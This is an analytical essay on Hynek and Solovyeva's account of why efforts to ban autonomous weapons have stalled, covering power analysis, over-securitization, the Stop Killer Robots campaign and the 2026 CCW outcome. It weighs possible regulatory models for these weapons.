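In *Theorizing international security regimes*, Hynek (2018) set out the method that he and Solovyeva later applied to autonomous weapons. A security regime is the set of rules and expectations that governs an issue such as landmines or nuclear testing. Hynek thought that the standard theories of international relations each explained only part of how such regimes work. His power-analytical approach examines four kinds of power together.

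The four kinds of power come from the political scientists Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall. Vincent explains in *In Corporate We Trust* (2023) that Barnett and Duvall classify power by two distinctions. Power can work through dealings between actors, or it can make the actors what they are. Either way, it can be direct or diffuse.

| | Direct | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Through dealings between actors** | Compulsory: one actor shapes another's actions or circumstances | Institutional: actors affect each other at a distance, through an institution |
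| **By making actors what they are** | Structural: actors' positions relative to each other determine their interests and capacities | Productive: shared knowledge and language determine what actors can be and do |

Hynek and Solovyeva's article *Operations of power in autonomous weapon systems* (2021) uses this scheme to examine attempts to ban the weapons and the "blocking coalitions" that resist them. According to Vincent, they see productive power as where "everything starts", because how people describe the weapons shapes the ethical debate about them. Surveys Vincent cites show how much the description matters. In a 2021 survey of 28 countries, 61% of adults opposed fully autonomous weapons. In a 2016 American study, 61% would support them if they were the most effective way to protect US troops. The samples differ, so the figures don't measure a change in opinion, but they suggest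 why campaigners talk about killer robots and governments talk about saving lives. The surveys don't show that public opinion changes what governments build.

Structural power helps to explain which states resist a ban on autonomous weapons. States with large weapons programmes have more to lose from a ban than states without them. But structural power isn't the only factor, since the three leading developers have taken different public positions.

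Institutional power explains how a few states can block a much larger group. The CCW works by consensus, so a minority can stop a treaty without persuading anyone. Bode and colleagues report that Russian delegates used procedural disputes to delay the discussion at two meetings in 2022. Russia calls the convention "an optimal forum" and would be unlikely to join one where it had no veto.

Compulsory power is direct pressure, and the campaigners have little of it. No coalition of smaller states can force the United States, Russia or China to give up a weapon. Technology companies might have more influence because they make much of the software. According to Vincent, Hynek and Solovyeva are doubtful because American companies have taken divided or even hypocritical positions, and Russian and Chinese companies find it hard to act independently of the state. Vincent thinks they underrate the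 industry, because large firms can afford to lose military contracts and a united refusal could stop or slow a project.

The history of Maven supports Hynek and Solovyeva on this point. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, but the Pentagon found other suppliers, and by 2026 Palantir's version was helping to select targets in a war. Vincent concedes that when one company refuses a contract, another usually takes it. A boycott would therefore have to include almost every capable firm to work.

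The scheme sorts causes better than it ranks them. If the consensus rule were the main obstacle, moving the talks to another forum should produce a treaty. If the great powers' interests were the main obstacle, the move might still produce a treaty, but without the states that matter most. The four labels alone don't show that institutional and structural power lead to these different expectations.

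### Rules that nobody negotiated

Bode and colleagues also think that ideas about proper conduct can take hold before any treaty exists, but they look for these ideas mainly in how armed forces design and use weapons, and less in how people talk about weapons. Their main example is air defence. Over decades, automation has left operators with less to do while making their remaining tasks more complex. To exercise real control, operators need to understand how the system reaches its results, know what is happening around them and be able to question the system's output. Bode and colleagues conclude that operators of air defence systems do not meet these conditions, and that armed forces have come to treat this weaker control as normal without any conference having approved it.

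Design choices can have the same effect. An engineer who broadens a target profile so that the weapon misses fewer enemy vehicles also increases the chance that it will hit something else. The engineer is judging how much harm is acceptable, though the choice may look like a technical setting.

This challenges Solovyeva and Hynek's emphasis on AI that can kill. They class Patriot as a scripted weapon and the F-35's software as support, which excludes both from the category they think the debate should address. If Bode and colleagues are right, governments learn from such systems how little human control they are willing to accept. Solovyeva and Hynek partly agree, since they endorse an earlier argument by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts that researchers should fully explore the precedents set by older weapons. Their definition can still distinguish an F-35 from an autonomous weapon, but it does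 not reliably identify which systems weaken human control.

### Is lethal autonomy still narrow and ambiguous?

In the 2023 article, Solovyeva and Hynek judged that lethal autonomy under development was still "bounded" and suited only to "very narrow tactical situations". The roboticist Ronald Arkin published both phrases in 2009, so they are weak evidence about weapons in the 2020s. Solovyeva and Hynek's own examples are more useful. For instance, reports that the Russian humanoid robot Fedor had learned to shoot with both hands caused alarm, but its makers had built it to assist astronauts, and it failed at that task.

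The early fighting in Ukraine supports their caution, since observers saw Russia use little AI. But Bode and colleagues' evidence ends in early 2023 and covers only the Russian side, so it can't show what either army has fielded since. Jamming gives both sides a strong reason to want drones that work without a radio link. Under the authors' definition, a drone that loses its signal but keeps flying towards a vehicle its pilot has marked resembles a homing missile, while one that searches an area and attacks soldiers nobody has marked would be an autonomous weapon.

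The use of Maven in the 2026 war shows that AI can greatly speed up killing while people still approve the targets. That makes the authors' distinction between military AI and autonomous weapons less reassuring than it may have seemed in 2023.

Current policy gives governments little reason to slow down. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) opens with statements by the leaders of all three powers. Vladimir Putin says that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, Xi Jinping calls for "complete self-reliance", and Donald Trump promises to do "whatever it takes" to lead. All three are talking about AI in general, as Solovyeva and Hynek's argument would predict, though speeches reveal little about secret weapons programmes. No treaty restrains those programmes either, and Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes governments as stuck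 on whether to negotiate a binding one.

The other judgement, that these weapons exist in a space of ambiguity, has held up better. Bächle and Bareis still found in 2025 that it was often "surprisingly unclear" which technologies people meant by autonomous weapons and what those technologies could do. This uncertainty makes it hard to say whether lethal autonomy is still narrow.

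## Why no ban has followed, and which arms control might work

### The Campaign's case

When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013, campaigners had already helped win treaties against three kinds of weapon: blinding lasers, anti-personnel landmines, and cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In each case they had stigmatized the weapon so strongly that governments found it hard to defend, and states concluded a treaty in much less than a decade. The laser ban was an especially encouraging precedent because it was preventive.

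The Stop Killer Robots campaign copied this approach. It called for a complete ban on developing, making and using fully autonomous weapons, arguing that nobody should leave life-and-death decisions to a machine. It grew to almost 200 organisations and won the support of more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize laureates. In 2019 it reported that a stigma was already forming around weapons without meaningful human control. It has recently relied more on current wars to make its case. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, and that states must start negotiating a legal instrument.

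Solovyeva and Hynek argue in the 2023 article that the strong stigma has worked against the ban. They start from securitization, a concept that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed in the 1990s. A speaker securitizes an issue by presenting it as an existential threat, and succeeds only if the audience accepts that emergency measures are justified. By over-securitization, Solovyeva and Hynek mean making a problem look far more urgent than an expert debate would suggest, intentionally or not. The exaggeration wins supporters, but it also gives opponents errors to attack. Solovyeva and Hynek concede that the Campaign had no easy alternative, since a balanced account of the technology would have led to endless argument and lost the sense of urgency.

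### Too many voices

Solovyeva and Hynek call the first cause of over-securitization "hybridization", by which they mean that the Campaign attracted so many allies that it lost control of its message. More than 4,500 researchers signed an open letter in 2015, and the heads of over a hundred AI and robotics companies signed another in 2017. Doctors, UN officials, the European Parliament and dozens of governments added their own warnings. Solovyeva and Hynek worry most about the scientists. They argue that researchers who join a campaign tend to select the facts that suit it, which makes it harder for audiences to tell evidence from advocacy.

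They find contradictions on three basic points. Human Rights Watch defined killer robots broadly enough to include weapons that attack only objects, while Amnesty International limited the term to weapons that attack people. The Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote that killer robots did not yet exist, while another campaigning website said they were "already here". The BBC reported a call to ban weapons controlled by AI, but the Red Cross had said that autonomous weapons do not have to contain AI.

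The last contradiction matters most to the authors, because a ban that is not limited to AI could also cover older weapons. They object that scripted lethal weapons have "long been seen as legitimate". But they count landmines among these weapons, and elsewhere in the article they present the landmine treaty as one of the great successes of stigmatizing a weapon.

Solovyeva and Hynek also define the speaker so broadly that contradictions are almost certain. They treat anyone who contributes to the cause as part of one "hybrid" actor, so a BBC headline and a Red Cross report count as conflicting statements from the same side. Any issue with wide press coverage would look incoherent by this standard. They accept that earlier disarmament efforts also involved many kinds of people, but argue that this variety does more damage in the case of killer robots, which are harder to define than nuclear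 or laser weapons. That is plausible, but they do not examine the earlier campaigns' statements for similar contradictions.

### Borrowed fears

The second cause is "grafting", the political scientist Richard Price's term for attaching a new norm to established ones. Price thought it had helped the campaign against landmines, which drew on the taboo against chemical weapons and on the laws of war. Grafting is therefore not a mistake in itself, but Solovyeva and Hynek object to what the Campaign and its supporters grafted their cause onto.

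One comparison is with weapons of mass destruction. A letter from health professionals warned that autonomous weapons could let very few people kill very many, and the film *Slaughterbots* showed swarms of small drones doing so. The authors consider the comparison misleading because autonomous weapons might have benefits in actual use, such as more precise targeting. It is also a discouraging precedent, since campaigners have made little progress against nuclear weapons. The comparison with blinding lasers fails because the 1995 protocol banned a particular weapon with one well-defined effect, permanent blindness, while autonomous weapons have no such single effect.

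Supporters of a ban also cited the fear that AI might turn against humanity, and evidence of racial and gender bias in software. The authors answer the point about bias by saying that algorithms reflect human decisions. This reply is weak because a person whom a biased weapon mistakes for a fighter is in the same danger whether the bias began with the machine or its makers.

Solovyeva and Hynek's most original example is *The Terminator*, the film in which a computer network called Skynet becomes conscious and sets out to destroy humanity. They call the link between weapons law and popular culture "diagonal grafting", because it joins two unrelated fields, and they blame it mainly on journalists. The roboticist Noel Sharkey said at the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that killer robots were not self-willed Terminators, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later said he had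 "failed miserably" to stop the press from using the image. But the Campaign chose its own name. Solovyeva and Hynek cite the scholars Rosert and Sauer, who say the killer-robot frame was intended to convey "a simple and dramatic message". They also cite Carpenter, who says the frame is often associated with images from the film and with weapons of mass destruction.

### How governments used the confusion

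Russia told the Geneva expert group in 2017 that the main problem was "the lack of working samples" of autonomous weapons. It accepted that states had sometimes banned weapons in advance, but said autonomous weapons were too broad a class and too poorly understood for such a ban. In 2018 China said that autonomous weapons "still lack a clear and agreed definition" and that states should discuss technical characteristics first. It also warned against prejudging an outcome that might hold back AI technology in general.

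In 2020 Christopher Ford, then a senior American arms control official, accused activists of building their message on imagery of Skynet, from *The Terminator*, because it was emotive. He asked of killer robots in that sense, "who wouldn't be opposed to them?" He could thus agree with the public about the film's robots without conceding anything about real weapons.

A US paper from 2018 fits the authors' argument less well. In it, American officials did benefit from the confusion between AI and weapons when they praised driverless cars and better medical diagnosis. But they also argued that automatically selecting and engaging targets could make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. That argument is about the weapons the Campaign opposes, so a clear definition would not have weakened it.

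### Did the stigma cause the failure?

Solovyeva and Hynek reached their conclusion through discourse analysis. They collected statements and images from the Campaign, its supporters, the press and governments, grouped similar claims, and looked for contradictions. They chose texts they considered representative and say the collection is not exhaustive. This method can show that the contradictions exist, but not how common they were or whether they changed any government's decision. They acknowledge that Chinese officials could raise their objections "regardless of their real motivation", so the vagueness may have given an excuse to a government that would have resisted anyway.

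Clear definitions helped to produce earlier weapons treaties, but they did not persuade the great powers to give up weapons they wanted. Landmines are easy to define, and Canada led the negotiation of a treaty on them outside the CCW in 1997. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions that ended in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, although all three have accepted the protocol on blinding lasers, a weapon that none of them depended on. The stigma on landmines has not proved permanent either, since several countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty, as Burkhalter notes for the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo.

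Military interest is the obvious rival explanation, but it does not always lead states to oppose negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed "major military powers" when the CCW's previous review conference failed to open negotiations in December 2021. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (2021), by the journalist Jeremy Kahn, listed the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents. All five have advanced armed forces. Yet some of the states that called for negotiations in 2025 had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots. In October 2026 France, Germany and Italy, all large arms producers, joined a group of 50 states asking for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes *Guardian*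 reporting.

The consensus rule explains how a few opponents can stop everyone else, but not why they want to. Supporters of a treaty could conclude one outside the CCW without the great powers, as happened with landmines. So far they have mostly kept trying in Geneva, where any agreement would include the countries with the most advanced programmes. When Solovyeva and Hynek ask why there is no ban, they do not separate the lack of any treaty from the lack of one that Russia and the United States would accept. The supporters' choice of forum helps to explain why there is no treaty at all, and the great powers' interests probably explain most of why there is none they would accept.

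Another problem with blaming vagueness is that a precise definition can itself be a loophole. Russia's 2018 definition, which excluded any weapon with an operator, was fairly precise, but Solovyeva and Hynek criticise it as a way of avoiding pressure. Their own definition of that year was similarly narrow, although they wanted to describe a category and Russia wanted to limit an obligation. A ban based on either text would have left every existing arsenal untouched. Solovyeva and Hynek nonetheless now urge campaigners to define the threat as precisely as possible "to close interpretive loopholes".

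Over-securitization may have made it easier for opponents to argue their case publicly, especially between 2017 and 2020. But the authors have not shown that a calmer campaign would have produced a ban.

### What happened when experts drafted a text

Solovyeva and Hynek end their 2023 article by suggesting that the best model for such a complex weapon may be an institutionalised expert debate, more concerned with establishing facts than with making a moral case, together with "a less ambitious, lowest common denominator strategy". They do not say who would count as an expert, where the debate would take place, what the minimum would include or whether it would be legally binding. The CCW set up a standing group of governmental experts in 2016, so an institution for such a debate existed during most of the decade they describe as a failure. They might reply that its members were diplomats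 under public pressure, but they do not propose a different body.

Recent events come close to testing the idea. In November 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations. At the March 2026 session a group of African states and others joined them, bringing the number above 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. On 4 September the experts adopted their final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript.

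Support also grew in New York, where the General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority but cannot impose a treaty. In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution urging the expert group to complete its work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported a new resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These votes overstate the support for a treaty. Halfway through the CCW review conference that November, Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

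The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The 128 member states agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years. The Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, published in The Jerusalem Post, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and adds that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

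This result fits poorly with the over-securitization explanation. Governments had spent three years on technical drafting, roughly what China had asked for in 2018, and had agreed on a report. If vagueness had been the main obstacle, opponents should have had less reason to resist. Russia's decisive objection was to a verb that implied a legal commitment, and did not concern science fiction. One conference cannot settle the matter, and the drafting may have left important terms unclear. But the outcome fits military interest and the consensus rule better than it fits over-securitization.

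The article looks better as a forecast. Solovyeva and Hynek wrote that strong stigmatization "will not work" with autonomous weapons, and the Campaign still has no ban after 13 years of public work. They also expected a broader coalition to fall short, and support from roughly 100 governments was not enough in November.

The conference reached something like a lowest common denominator. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that campaigners used that phrase as a complaint, while the Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward". Both judgements are reasonable. Russia and the United States remain in a process with a deadline, which they might have left if the others had insisted on more. But under a consensus rule, the least willing state determines the lowest common denominator, so advising states to seek it gives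 them little guidance on what to ask for.

### Which rules could work?

A full ban, the Campaign's original demand, would be the clearest rule and the easiest to explain to the public, but it is hard to decide what it should cover. The Red Cross's wide definition would prohibit missile defences already in service, while Russia's narrow one would prohibit almost nothing. The great powers would probably stay out of a wide ban, though a treaty without them could still strengthen the stigma against these weapons and restrain its members' arms exports.

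Many supporters of new law now favour two tiers, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked the November conference for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that over the next two years states are to work out which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which they can merely regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). In the expert talks, one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the negotiations.

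Voluntary commitments are the least demanding option. In 2018 the expert group agreed on ten possible guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, objected that the language was not binding. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with existing law. Voluntary commitments can include countries that reject a treaty, and armed forces can adopt them quickly. But governments can also drop them quickly, and are most likely to do so in a war, when they matter most.

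Solovyeva and Hynek do not choose between these models. Their "lowest common denominator" could mean a voluntary declaration or a short binding protocol. Still, the two-tier model suits their analysis best because disputes over definitions would weaken it less. A government could escape every obligation under a simple ban by defining its weapon out of the category, whereas a two-tier treaty could still limit where, when and against what an army may use that weapon.

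Solovyeva and Hynek's two-axis scheme could help draw the line between the tiers, though they do not propose this. States could prohibit AI-driven weapons that attack people and regulate scripted weapons such as Harpy and Patriot. The South Korean sentry gun would be the hard case. A ban based on their definition would permit the gun's automatic mode, but Peter Maurer, then president of the Red Cross, said in 2021 that states should rule out using autonomous weapons against human beings, which would prohibit that mode.
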